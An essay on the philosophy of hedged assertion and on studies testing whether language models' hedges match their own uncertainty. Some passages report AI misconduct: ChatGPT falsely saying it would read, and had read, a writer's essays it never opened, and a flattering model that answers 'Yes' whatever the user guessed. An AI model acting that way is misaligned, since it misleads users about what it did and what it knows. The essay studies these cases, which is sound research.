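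A weak assertion of the date, such as "Perhaps it opened in 1890," only rules out agreement that the date is wrong. The speaker still can't immediately add, "In fact, it didn't." That would be as unacceptable as Incurvati and Schlöder's example, "Perhaps X or Y will win the election. In fact, neither of them will."

Weak assertions have logical consequences too. Suppose a speaker accepts that if the bridge opened in 1890, it is older than Tower Bridge, and then says that perhaps it did open in 1890. The speaker must now grant that perhaps it is older than Tower Bridge. If the speaker denied that it is older, they would also have to deny that it opened in 1890, which they ruled out by saying that perhaps it did.

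Weak assertion comes in only one strength, which is a problem for a general theory of hedges. "Probably" does more than keep a possibility open. Incurvati and Schlöder conjecture that it also modifies the speech act, and that a theory of probability could supply the missing degrees, but they leave this for later work. The linguist Sarah Murray holds that a mid-sentence phrase like "I think" either weakens the proposal to a possibility or removes the proposal. Van Elswyk raises a similar objection to her account, that neither option fits "probably".

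### Changing the claim instead

The main argument for treating hedges as part of the content of a claim is that most of them can occur inside larger sentences, where there is no separate speech act to weaken. A speaker who says "Every day it might be raining" isn't making a tentative assertion for each day. Eric Swanson used such sentences to argue against the idea that "might" only expresses the speaker's attitude. Van Elswyk, citing Swanson among others, makes the same objection to the view that hedging adverbs, auxiliaries and adjectives modify the force of a speech act, because they occur within the scope of tenses, quantifiers, attitude verbs and questions.

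A defender of the commitment view could say that hedging words have two meanings, one for weakening a speech act and one for use inside sentences. Van Elswyk replies that every word that can hedge would then need two meanings, and the weakening one would have to appear in exactly the conversations where the word hedges. Incurvati and Schlöder concede only that "might" contributes to content, and they keep "perhaps" as a modifier of force. They can then explain "might" in terms of "perhaps", because the two words support the same inferences in a plain statement.

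Even if "might" and "probably" contribute to the content, it is hard to say what they contribute. Seth Yalcin showed in 2007 that they don't simply report the speaker's ignorance. It makes sense to ask someone to "suppose it is raining and I don't know that it is raining", but not to "suppose it is raining and it might not be raining".

On the standard account, "might" means that something is compatible with a body of knowledge, which the context determines. Incurvati and Schlöder describe an exchange that is hard to explain on this account. Alice can't find her keys, and Bob says they might be in the car. "No," says Alice, "I just checked." If Bob was speaking of his own knowledge, his claim was true and Alice had no reason to say no. If he was speaking of what he and Alice knew between them, he was in no position to make the claim, because he didn't know what she had found.

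Sarah Moss's account does not require choosing whose knowledge is at issue. A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 for none to 1 for certainty. In van Elswyk's summary of Moss, "The corgi probably splooted" can have a property of credences as its content, and a speaker who asserts it instructs the hearer to have a credence above 0.5 that the corgi splooted (lay flat with its legs out behind it). Moss allows another reading, on which the same sentence is about some body of evidence. Yalcin has also defended probabilistic contents. If "might" works in a similar way, Alice is rejecting the confidence Bob recommends, not disputing what he knew.

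Treating a hedge as recommending a range of confidence requires revising the account of what can be asserted, because such a recommendation is not true or false in the straightforward way that a proposition is. According to Cariani's *Assertion and Modality*, the main question that modal language raises for the theory of assertion is whether everything people assert has propositional content.

Van Elswyk objects that Moss's distinction between readings doesn't match the distinction between hedging and not hedging. A speaker who is asked "Is it unlikely that James Bond is in London?" answers "Yes, it is unlikely", and an eavesdropper with better information says "No it's not—Bond is almost certainly in London." By Moss's own test, the speaker's claim is probabilistic, because someone can reject it merely by having different probabilities. But the speaker isn't hedging, because the question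 was about likelihood.

Content theorists have a good reply, which is that the hedge need not weaken the speaker's commitment. "I don't know, but it probably opened in 1890" is a fine answer to "When did it open?", because the speaker disclaims knowledge of the date and then asserts that 1890 is probable. The same sentence is a bad answer to "When did it probably open?", because the speaker disclaims knowledge of what they then assert. The speaker commits fully to the same content in both cases, and only the question differs.

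The view that a hedge changes the claim works well for "probably" and "likely", which add a probability to the claim, but much less well for "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" as an answer to "Which plant wilted?" The content of that sentence is only Theresa's opinion and doesn't include the speaker's tentative backing for the monstera as the answer. "I think" at the end of a sentence raises the same problem, since it is hard to hear as part of the claim.

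### The objection that commitment and position fall together

Benton and van Elswyk argue that commitment theories can't explain hedging. They call a theory representational if it holds that asserting something involves representing one's epistemic position towards it. Commitment theories are not representational, because they treat asserting as taking on a duty, and any impression that the speaker believes the claim as a side effect. MacFarlane explains the side effect by saying that people don't normally take on a duty to vindicate something they don't believe. Rescorla says that people don't normally present something as a reason without at least pretending to believe it.

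Benton and van Elswyk concentrate on the word "normally". If the duty is essential to assertion and the represented position is not, an assertion in abnormal circumstances should be able to carry the duty without representing the position, yet the two seem to vary together. Hedges alter the represented position, but if that position is inessential, altering it can't alter the essential duty. A commitment theory should then predict, falsely, that "Jane left the party, I think" represents a weaker position but leaves the speaker's commitment as strong as it would be without the hedge.

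The argument assumes that a hedge affects the speaker's position first, but a commitment theorist can say that it affects the duty directly. On Shapiro's version of the theory, taking responsibility for supporting a claim expresses belief because people don't usually do so unless they believe the claim. Likewise, people who take on only the duty to show that 1890 is probable give hearers grounds to think that they find it probable, but no grounds to think that they know it. Commitment and apparent position weaken together because hearers infer the position from the commitment.

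However, the duty has to be narrower than the one in Shapiro's first clause. That clause requires a speaker to cite "some warrant" for the truth of the claim, and most people who say "I think it opened in 1890" could cite some. The hedge must therefore change how much warrant the speaker needs. A flat assertion might require enough to settle the question, "probably" enough to make 1890 more likely than not, and "perhaps" only enough to keep 1890 a possibility. With this change to the clause, the objection no longer shows that commitment theories cannot explain hedging.

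There is also some evidence that speakers can take less responsibility for a claim while still signaling that they know it. "Don't hold me to this, but" has this effect if it works as intended. Van Elswyk reasonably doesn't count such phrases as hedges, but they are easier to explain if speakers can adjust their commitments directly.

The reply must still answer van Elswyk's objection that theories based on responsibility don't explain why hedges are words about evidence and attitudes. The obvious explanation is that telling people what support one has also tells them what support they may ask for. But then a hedge sets the speaker's duty to give support by conveying the speaker's epistemic position, so conveying that position is no longer a side effect. A commitment theorist who accepts this can still deny that asserting consists in representing an epistemic position, but would then disagree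 with van Elswyk mostly about whether the commitment or the representation comes first.

### Whether a hedged assertion is an assertion

On the traditional view, a hedged sentence is used to perform a weaker act than assertion. Philosophers group assertions with conjectures, guesses, predictions and reports, and one way to distinguish these acts is by the epistemic position that goes with each. On this view, someone who says "Jane, I guess, left the party" is guessing. Benton and van Elswyk find some support for this in the fact that many verbs for the weaker acts can also serve as hedges.

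Defenders of the knowledge norm need some way to classify hedged statements as something other than plain assertions, so that the norm doesn't condemn people who openly guess. But this classification requires many kinds of speech act, potentially one for every position a speaker could take. A theory of assertion should also still explain what the hedge modifies. And many philosophers define testimony as a kind of assertion, so the classification implies that, on their definitions, a witness who says "I think it was the blue car" has given no testimony.

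Rachel McKinnon, by contrast, counts the whole group as assertions. Her norm requires speakers to have supportive reasons for what they assert, and how good those reasons must be depends on the context. A hedged claim can easily meet that norm, but Benton and van Elswyk's objection to loosening the norm applies here: if a modest reason already entitles someone to say "Jane left the party", adding "I think" serves no purpose.

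Sanford Goldberg's norm also varies with context, with knowledge as the default, but he treats guesses as separate from assertions. Claims with "I think" or "probably" don't fit clearly into either category. If they are assertions, a speaker who hedges where the context requires knowledge announces that they are breaking the norm. Goldberg suggested to Benton and van Elswyk that these might be "assertions by courtesy", which listeners accept because the speaker is trying to help. Benton and van Elswyk reply that announcing a breach doesn't excuse it.

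This would be less of a problem for Mandelkern and Dorst, who hold that people may assert what they believe and that belief doesn't require much confidence. On their view, someone who says "I believe Jane left" could be asserting that Jane left, and be entitled to assert it. "Perhaps Jane left" still couldn't be such an assertion, because people say "perhaps" about things they don't believe.

On the content view, "Jane probably left" is an ordinary assertion about probability. The commitment view leaves open whether a hedged statement is still an assertion. Shapiro suggests one way to decide. Someone who asserts a proposition licenses others to describe them as having expressed a truth, but Shapiro thinks that someone who merely conjectures it does not. By that standard, "It opened in 1890, I think" is closer to a conjecture, because a hearer who repeats the date can't defend it by saying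 that the speaker settled the matter.

### How a speaker breaks a graded commitment

A speaker who makes a flat assertion has to withdraw it if it turns out false. Calling a claim "likely" carries a narrower duty, which the speaker can meet even if the claim turns out false. One way to catch a failure is to ask why the claim was likely, since a speaker who has no answer has failed in that duty. Otherwise, a failure shows up only over many claims.

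Suppose that "likely" commits a speaker to about a 70 percent chance of being right, and that the speaker uses it for a series of unrelated claims:

| Claims marked "likely" | Expected to be true | Found to be true | Chance of a result this low or lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | about 15% |
| 20 | 14 | 10 | about 5% |
| 100 | 70 | 40 | less than one in a billion |

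If "likely" means a 70% chance, one false claim doesn't break the speaker's commitment, because about three in ten should be false. Five true claims out of ten is unremarkable, but ten out of twenty begins to look suspicious. Over a hundred claims, the expected number of true ones is 70, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 (the square root of 100 × 0.7 × 0.3). If only 40 are true, the result is more than six standard deviations below what the speaker promised. The speaker may be able to excuse each false claim individually, but together they show that "likely" was the wrong word.

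The result depends on what "likely" means. If it means only "more likely than not", a speaker whose claims each had a 50 percent chance of being right would still get 40 or fewer out of 100 right about 3 percent of the time. Such a score is therefore grounds for suspicion but far from conclusive. The result also depends on the claims being unrelated. A hundred opening dates taken from one faulty railway timetable could all be wrong together, and would count as little more than a single mistake.

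On Brandom's account, speakers who too often fail to defend their claims, or whose claims too often prove false, can lose their authority, so that hearers can no longer answer a challenge by citing them. With graded commitments, someone has to keep a record of how a speaker's claims turn out before the speaker can lose authority this way, because a person who hears one "likely" and finds the claim false has learned almost nothing about the speaker.

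A speaker can breach the commitment that "likely" expresses even when their overall record matches the word. If "likely" means a chance of about 70 percent, a speaker who applies it to 100 claims should be right about 70 times. That will also happen if 50 of the claims each have a 95 percent chance of being true and the other 50 each have a 45 percent chance, although the speaker has then understated half of the claims and overstated the rest.

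Now suppose that 98 of the hundred claims are true. On the commitment view, a speaker who took on a duty to have reasonably good grounds has more than met it. On the content view, the speaker was right throughout if "likely" means that the chance is above one half. If it means that the chance is about 70 percent, the speaker was wrong about nearly all of the claims, and a hearer who adopted that figure was less confident than the evidence allowed.

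## What a hedge could be when a language model produces it

Accounts of hedging usually assume a speaker who knows, thinks or guesses things and can take responsibility for them. A language model may not be such a speaker. It calculates which words are likely to come next, and developers adjust it with further training, often on people's ratings of its answers. If it outputs "I think the Forth Bridge opened in 1890", the words "I think" could be at least three things.

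A language model's hedging words could report the model's own uncertainty, which would make them a hedge in the ordinary sense (the "report view"). They could be a public signal of how far to rely on the claim (the "signal view"), like the grade a machine stamps on a box of eggs. The grade's accuracy depends on the eggs, and the machine doesn't need an opinion of them. Or the words could be a phrase the model picked up in training, with no commitment behind it for a hedge to weaken (the "phrasing view").

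### A report of the model's uncertainty

The report view is right only if the model has an internal state that works like being sure or unsure, and that state helps cause the hedge. The model needn't be conscious. It also needn't inspect itself before it hedges, since people rarely examine their confidence before they say "I think".

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, review evidence that language models have states somewhat like beliefs. Marks and Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa, so these states functioned partly as beliefs do. Williams and Bayne conclude only that models probably have representations somewhat like beliefs, and they acknowledge that other researchers urge caution.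 The experiment also concerned truth rather than confidence, and a state that separates true statements from false ones needn't reflect how sure the model is.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments on whether models can report their internal states. Conversation alone can't show this, because a genuine self-report and an invented one can read the same. The experiments therefore inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activity and measured the effect on what the model reported about itself. In some scenarios, models noticed the concept and identified it correctly. This doesn't show that a model can tell when it is unsure of a date, but a similar method could test hedges by changing a model's internal activity to make it less certain and checking whether it writes "I think".

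If the report view is right, van Elswyk's positional norm applies to models almost unchanged, so models, like human speakers, are allowed to hedge what they know. But the report view would be hard to defend if models' hedges were generally unrelated to their uncertainty.

### A signal that works without beliefs

The signal view doesn't need the model to have beliefs, but it helps if the model's words mean something. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that they do in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may slip and say that rats do. The sentence is then false, although the speaker never intended to use the word "rats". So a word can carry its conventional meaning without a matching intention. They argue that chatbots also select words, through mechanisms shaped by exposure to human language, and that this is enough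 for the words to keep their meanings. They compare chatbots to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules.

On this account, "probably" has its usual meaning in a chatbot's answer, and a reader can object that 1890 wasn't probable at all. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether the chatbot itself asserts anything. Their argument therefore fits well with the view that "probably" changes the content of a claim, and less well with the view that a hedge lowers a speaker's commitment.

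Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, disagree, arguing that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. The slip about rats is a good reply, although a defender could say that the slip gets its meaning from a speaker who has many other linguistic intentions. The signal view could survive even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right, because a reader could still notice that dates accompanied by the letters "probably" turn out wrong more often than dates without them.

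The comparison with eggs is weakest on who is responsible for the grade. A packing company chooses its criteria and answers for the stamp. Stone and Stojnić point out that engineers design chatbots but don't design the form and content of their output in any transparent way. A developer can encourage hedging in general, but nobody at the company examined the claim about the Forth Bridge and decided to add "probably". Readers can only learn how reliable claims marked "probably" are from a record of how often such claims turn out to be true.

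### A phrase with nothing behind it

The phrasing view starts from how chatbots learn their style. Developers commonly train them against a reward model, a program that scores answers according to what human raters tend to prefer. Stone and Stojnić note that a reward model could favour certain words, whatever those words mean in context. They imagine a flattering system that begins with "Yes" whether the user's guess is right or wrong. If raters like answers that sound modest, a model could learn to add "I think" in the same way, both to claims it makes every time it is asked and to claims that change from one answer to the next.

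That explains where hedges might come from. The further claim, that there is no commitment for them to lower, depends on arguments that current models don't assert anything.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements. A system must produce outputs with descriptive functions, so that the outputs have the job of being true or informative rather than merely likely as text. And the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. Their verdict depends on how developers trained the system:

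| System | Outputs with descriptive functions | Open to sanction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trained model without fine-tuning | No | Not needed to rule out assertion |
| Model fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" | Possibly | No |

Butlin and Viebahn set three conditions for sanction. People must keep track of how credible the system is, the system must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. According to Williams and Bayne's summary, Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can track a chatbot's credibility, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to it because human ratings shape their training. Current systems fail the last condition. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes their verdict on two chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. People can mark down these systems' answers, but this isn't bad for the systems, because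 they have no interests. Both chatbots are old now, but a more capable successor would also fail unless it had interests, which Butlin and Viebahn think would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

To show why the last condition matters, they describe a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature or that anyone has sanctioned it. Suppose it also had an amber light that came on when it was due for recalibration. The light would usefully warn people to trust the reading less, but it wouldn't reduce the thermometer's commitment to the reading, because the thermometer never had any.

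Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion from the ethics of conversation. He uses "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge, in which speakers give their word as part of a joint inquiry. At its best, assertion requires cooperation, and cooperative speakers have what he calls discursive respect, which means they give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and act accordingly. Anyone who receives this respect in a cooperative activity owes it in return, since otherwise they take advantage of the other person's effort.

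Almotahari then argues that people don't owe chatbots discursive respect. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. If chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe it in return. Since users don't, he concludes that chatbots lack it, so they can't speak cooperatively and therefore can't assert. He thinks a mechanical equivalent of respect wouldn't change this, because anything with the same role in conversation would create the same obligation.

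The argument is persuasive that closing the tab doesn't insult the model, but it is less persuasive about knowledge. Almotahari's notion of respect combines a disposition to get things right for the other person with a standing that entitles the speaker to fair treatment. A machine might have something close to the disposition without the standing. Closing the tab would then be no insult, but the machine's hedges could still serve as warnings to users about shaky claims. Almotahari partly allows for this. He suggests that people may learn from models as they do from reliable clocks, or as animals learn from one another's signals, but he doesn't count that as assertion.

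So a model's hedges can be useful to readers even if the model asserts nothing. The phrasing view therefore depends on its claim about training as well as its claim about commitment.

### Giving the chatbot some responsibility

Löhr agrees that it is hard to see how a chatbot could be responsible for what it outputs, but he thinks people can't make sense of talking to one without treating it as if it were. A user who complains that a film didn't start at eight, when the chatbot said it would, presupposes that the statement committed somebody to something. A common proposal is that the chatbot speaks as a proxy for the company behind it. Löhr accepts this for orders and payments. But he thinks it makes little sense to hold the company responsible when a chatbot that is still learning from its user wrongly says that the sun is shining. The engineers didn't control that statement and couldn't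 have predicted it.

Either chatbots don't speak, and people lack the words to describe what they do, or people need a broader notion of responsibility that covers chatbots. Löhr prefers the broader notion. A hedge would then lower a chatbot's responsibility, so a chatbot that called the eight o'clock start "likely" would owe the user less than one that stated it flatly.

We may not have to choose either side of this dilemma. Stone and Stojnić describe how chatbot output can be meaningful, and true or false, without concluding that the chatbot has made a commitment. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, so a hedge could belong to a character that the user plays along with. Löhr's account also gives an odd result for graded claims. He holds the company liable for a defective product if errors persist for months. But a misuse of "likely"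 usually shows up only over many claims, so the company would often be answerable for the word after all.

As a compromise, Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make proto-assertions, as toddlers do. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day is doing something like asserting, although the toddler may only partly understand the words and the rules. Chatbots have a different mix of strengths and gaps. They defend claims, explain them and withdraw them when challenged, at least in their outward behaviour. If commitment comes in degrees, a chatbot's hedge could lower a commitment that was already partial, though it is hard to say how much commitment would remain. Chatbots still lack interests on this view, and Williams and Bayne treat that as a reason to count them as borderline cases.

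### What "I think" needs that "probably" does not

Taken literally, "I think it opened in 1890" requires a speaker that thinks so. "It probably opened in 1890" can be a statement about evidence, which a program without thoughts can get right, just as a forecasting program can correctly give a 60 percent chance of rain. On Moss's account, "probably" can also recommend a level of confidence to the hearer, which may be good advice regardless of the adviser's mental state.

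It is fairly clear whose evidence makes 1890 probable if a chatbot has retrieved three histories of the bridge and two give that date. It is less clear when the date comes from training, because the model doesn't normally have the training text available to weigh. But "probably" at least refers to something outside the speaker that a user could look for.

Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it replied, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". It hadn't retrieved her essays. Stone and Stojnić argue that the reply's first-person words have their ordinary meaning, and so falsely described how the system worked. A chatbot that lacks thoughts would make a smaller mistake of the same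 kind every time it output "I think".

The natural follow-up questions also differ. A user who asks "Why is it probable?" is asking for evidence, which they can check, while "Why do you think so?" invites another self-description. When Guinzburg challenged ChatGPT, it said that it could usually read posts on Medium but had failed to open one on Substack, though it hadn't read the Medium posts either.

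Leaving out "I" doesn't always remove the suggestion of a personal judgement. ChatGPT called one of Guinzburg's essays "stunning", a word that normally expresses the speaker's own opinion and requires having read the work. "Probably" is safer because it can be about the evidence, and "reportedly" is safer still if there is a report.

"I think" can still be useful despite this. On the report view, it may even be true, if belief-like states are enough for thinking. On the signal view, it could misdescribe the model and still mark the dates that most need checking. But people would have to learn to read it as a grade of reliability, even though its wording encourages them to imagine a person with a hunch.

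### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions about which claims a model hedges:

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | Hedges follow the model's internal uncertainty | The model hedges firm and shaky answers alike |
| Signal | Hedges sort true claims from false, and readers can use them | Hedged claims are true as often as flat ones |
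| Phrasing | Hedges follow wording, topic and training style | Hedges stay with the same claims when wording and style change |

Under the signal view, hedges can be bad signals, so the result in that view's row would show that the hedges are worthless as a guide to truth, but not that the model has no beliefs.

The report view and the signal view differ on the model that consistently gives 1883, a wrong date, for the opening of the Forth Bridge. If the model's hedges report its uncertainty, it should state the date flatly because its answer is consistent. If they sort true claims from false, it should hedge because the date is wrong. On the phrasing view, the hedge depends on how the user asks, not on the model's consistency or the date's accuracy. It might appear when the user asks nervously and vanish when the user asks for a one-line answer, although the model gives 1883 both times.

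Other cases are harder to tell apart. A model might hedge medical claims more than claims about bridges because its developers trained it to sound careful about health. If it also makes more mistakes about health, its hedged claims will be wrong somewhat more often than its unhedged ones, and its hedges may also track its uncertainty. A better test compares claims within one topic and keeps the wording of the questions the same. If the hedged medical claims are no less reliable than the unhedged ones, the hedges seemed informative only because of the difference between topics.

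The signal view, unlike the other two, depends on how readers interpret the hedge. Even if a model used "likely" only for claims that are true 70 percent of the time, the word would mislead a reader who took it to mean 95 percent.

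## Whether models' hedges follow their own uncertainty

If a model's hedges reflect its own uncertainty, it should hedge the answers it is unsure of and state the rest flatly. To check this, researchers need to measure how sure the model is of each claim and how sure its wording sounds. Yona and colleagues developed a way to measure both in 2024, and later studies have kept the main idea.

### How researchers measure the match

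Suppose a model outputs "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890". The researchers put the same question to it another K times, usually 20. Models pick their words partly at random, so the new answers can differ. A second model, acting as a judge, marks which of the new answers contradict the original. Intrinsic confidence in a claim A is one minus the share that do:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict A) / K

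If 8 of the 20 new answers give a different year, the model's confidence in 1890 is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6.

The judge also scores how decisive the original answer sounds, from 0 to 1. A flat assertion gets about 1, and a claim with "probably" gets about 0.7. For an answer that makes a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

At a confidence of 0.6, the flat answer scores 0.6 and "The Forth Bridge probably opened in 1890" scores 0.9. Needless hedging also lowers the score. If all 20 new answers had given 1890, the flat answer would score 1 and the hedged one 0.7.

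A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high on easy questions, because a model that never hedges would score its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight, so that a model that never hedges gets 0.5.

The score measures faithful calibration, which is how well a model's hedges match its own uncertainty, so computing it doesn't require knowing when the bridge opened. Liu and Cohan class *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) among the studies that instead compare expressed confidence with accuracy.

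### What models do by default and when asked to hedge

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models, all now old, on two sets of factual questions. With ordinary instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged, even when their answers varied a lot between attempts. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on one of the sets. Even then, decisiveness was only weakly linked to confidence, as the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and flatly stated others that varied between attempts.

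Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise in *MetaFaith* on a larger scale, with 16 models and 10 datasets. When the models weren't asked to hedge, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The researchers then tried four simple prompts asking the models to express uncertainty, and the best prompt for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording made little difference. Because the researchers picked the best prompts after seeing the scores, the improvement looks somewhat larger than a developer could expect in practice.

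Some of the lowest default scores look odd. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both score 0.00 on a dataset about detecting hallucinations, which at face value means that nearly every answer was as badly mismatched as possible. Empty bins might explain the zeros. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that when confidence falls in a narrow range, the result can depend on how researchers treat bins with few or no answers.

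Liu and colleagues also call their remedy *MetaFaith*. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The most successful kind describes the model as highly sensitive to its own confidence and gives examples of hedging language. On PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure people and works, these prompts raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and that of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from 0.53 to as much as 0.74. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

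To test whether telling a model to consult its own confidence makes it do so, Liu and colleagues removed the talk of self-awareness from the prompt and kept the examples of hedges. GPT-4o-Mini and Llama still reached 0.68 or 0.69. In all four models tested this way, the examples alone produced at least about half of the gain. The rest seems to come from describing the model as self-aware, but a prompt can change how a model writes without giving it better access to its own states.

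### Why a higher score can mislead

A model can raise its score without matching its hedges to its confidence at all. Suppose confidence ranges evenly from 0 to 1, as the equal weighting of bins in effect assumes, and the model always sounds equally sure, with decisiveness d. The average gap is then (d² + (1 − d)²)/2, which gives these scores:

| How the model words every answer | Decisiveness | Binned score |
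| --- | --- | --- |
| Flatly | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "Highly likely" | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that always answers flatly would score 0.5, which Yona and colleagues call the baseline and Liu and Cohan describe as the score when decisiveness is unrelated to confidence. But a model that attached "probably" to every answer would score 0.71, even though its hedges would be useless.

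GPT-4o-Mini's score of 0.75 is therefore no higher than it would have got by calling every answer a toss-up, though this doesn't mean it did so. People preferred the *MetaFaith* answers to those from a simple request for hedges 83 percent of the time, but they may have liked the new wording for reasons other than how well the hedges matched the model's confidence. Testing that match requires checking whether the answers become more decisive as the model's confidence rises and less decisive as it falls.

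Liu and colleagues report the correlation between models' average decisiveness and average confidence for the default and simple prompts. For 14 of the 16 models, it was too weak to distinguish from chance. But the correlation compares averages across datasets, so it could miss a model that is more decisive when it is more confident within each dataset.

### Whether models have a code of their own

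The judge scores decisiveness by how people read the words, so a model could fail that test and still hedge consistently. For example, it might use "perhaps" only for claims that 19 of 20 new answers support. Most readers would take the word as a sign of doubt, but someone who knew the model's habits would understand how strongly the claim was supported. In 2026, Liu and Cohan investigated whether models hedge in this consistent way.

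Liu and Cohan asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets, covering obscure facts, science exams, common misconceptions and several kinds of reasoning. They told the models to convey their uncertainty by hedging and to use at most one hedge per sentence. Another model then picked out the confidence markers. Liu and Cohan dropped any sentence with more than one marker and any marker that appeared fewer than ten times, and they treated the absence of a hedge as its own marker.

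For each marker they computed what they call marker internal confidence, the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contain it. For marker E, model M and dataset D,

MIC(E, M, D) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s)

where the sum runs over the S sentences in which the model used E. If a model used "I think" in four sentences about bridges, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the marker's internal confidence would be 2.8/4, or 0.7. (Four sentences are too few for the study's threshold. GPT-5 averaged about 500 per marker.)

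The results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, are one example. PopQA and SimpleQA contain hard factual questions, SciQ science exam questions, and HaluEval tests whether the model can detect hallucinations.

| Hedge | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
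| apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The PopQA column is in a sensible order, with "probably" highest and "possibly" lowest, but "might" is highest on SimpleQA and "presumably" is highest on SciQ. Consistency depends more on the task than on the word. For example, Qwen3-32B is much more consistent when it calls a SciQ answer "possibly" right than when it calls a PopQA answer "probably" right.

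### Four tests of consistency

Liu and Cohan measure how well such a code holds up in several ways, of which four matter most here.

Within-task error tests whether a hedge keeps its meaning on new questions of the same kind. It measures how far the confidence of individual sentences containing the hedge in one part of a dataset lies from the hedge's average confidence in the other part. Cross-task error is calculated the same way, but with the average taken from one dataset and the sentences from another. Someone who learned from PopQA what Qwen3-32B means by "probably" would expect a confidence of 0.66, and would be off by about 0.3 on SciQ.

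Spread measures how much a model's confidence differs from one hedge to another. It is the standard deviation of the markers' averages within a task, divided by their mean. The six PopQA values above have a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 0.05, so their spread is 0.09. If every hedge went with the same confidence, the spread would be zero.

Rank correlation tests whether the hedges keep the same order from task to task, whatever their exact values. It is 1 if the order never changes, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. A selection of the models gives the following results:

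| Model | Within-task error | Cross-task error | Spread | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without flat sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
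| Llama3.3-70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The within-task errors are small, from 0.08 to 0.16 across all 13 models. Part of this error is noise from the method. If a model's true rate of agreement is 0.7, an estimate from 20 independent samples will miss it by about 0.08 on average, so even a perfectly steady hedge would show some error. But a small error doesn't show that the choice of hedge matters. On an easy task where confidence is nearly always about 0.9, guessing 0.9 for every sentence, whatever its hedge, would rarely be far wrong.

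Errors grow when the task changes, and GPT-5's more than doubles, from 0.11 to 0.26. The markers' averages tend to be higher on datasets where the model is more accurate, with a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-5. The same word therefore accompanies more consistent answers in easy subjects than in hard ones. To interpret it, a reader would need to know how good the model is at the subject, and would then need the hedge less.

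Liu and Cohan's text gives the spread as 0.17 to 0.29, but their table of results runs from 0.08 to 0.29, with GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models below the range in the text. The conclusion still holds, because the lower figures mean that those models separate their hedges even less. Liu and Cohan also checked that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, so the hedges had room to differ. But a few very unsure answers would be enough to produce that range, and if most answers were consistent, the averages would still be close together.

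Leaving out the flat (unhedged) sentences weakens the rank correlations, which otherwise look like the best evidence for a private code. Gemini-2.5-Flash drops from 0.86 to 0.39 and Gemini-3-Flash from 0.76 to almost zero. One item can keep a correlation positive even when the others reverse their order. Suppose the order from most to least confident is flat, "probably", "maybe", "might" on one task and flat, "might", "maybe", "probably" on another. The rank correlation is 0.2 with the flat sentences and −1 without them.

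A few models don't fit the pattern. When the flat sentences are excluded, Llama3.3-70B's correlation rises to 0.80, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B's stays at 0.78. Liu and Cohan also found that some models, especially larger ones, have several clusters of markers at different levels of confidence, so their hedges may distinguish only a few broad levels.

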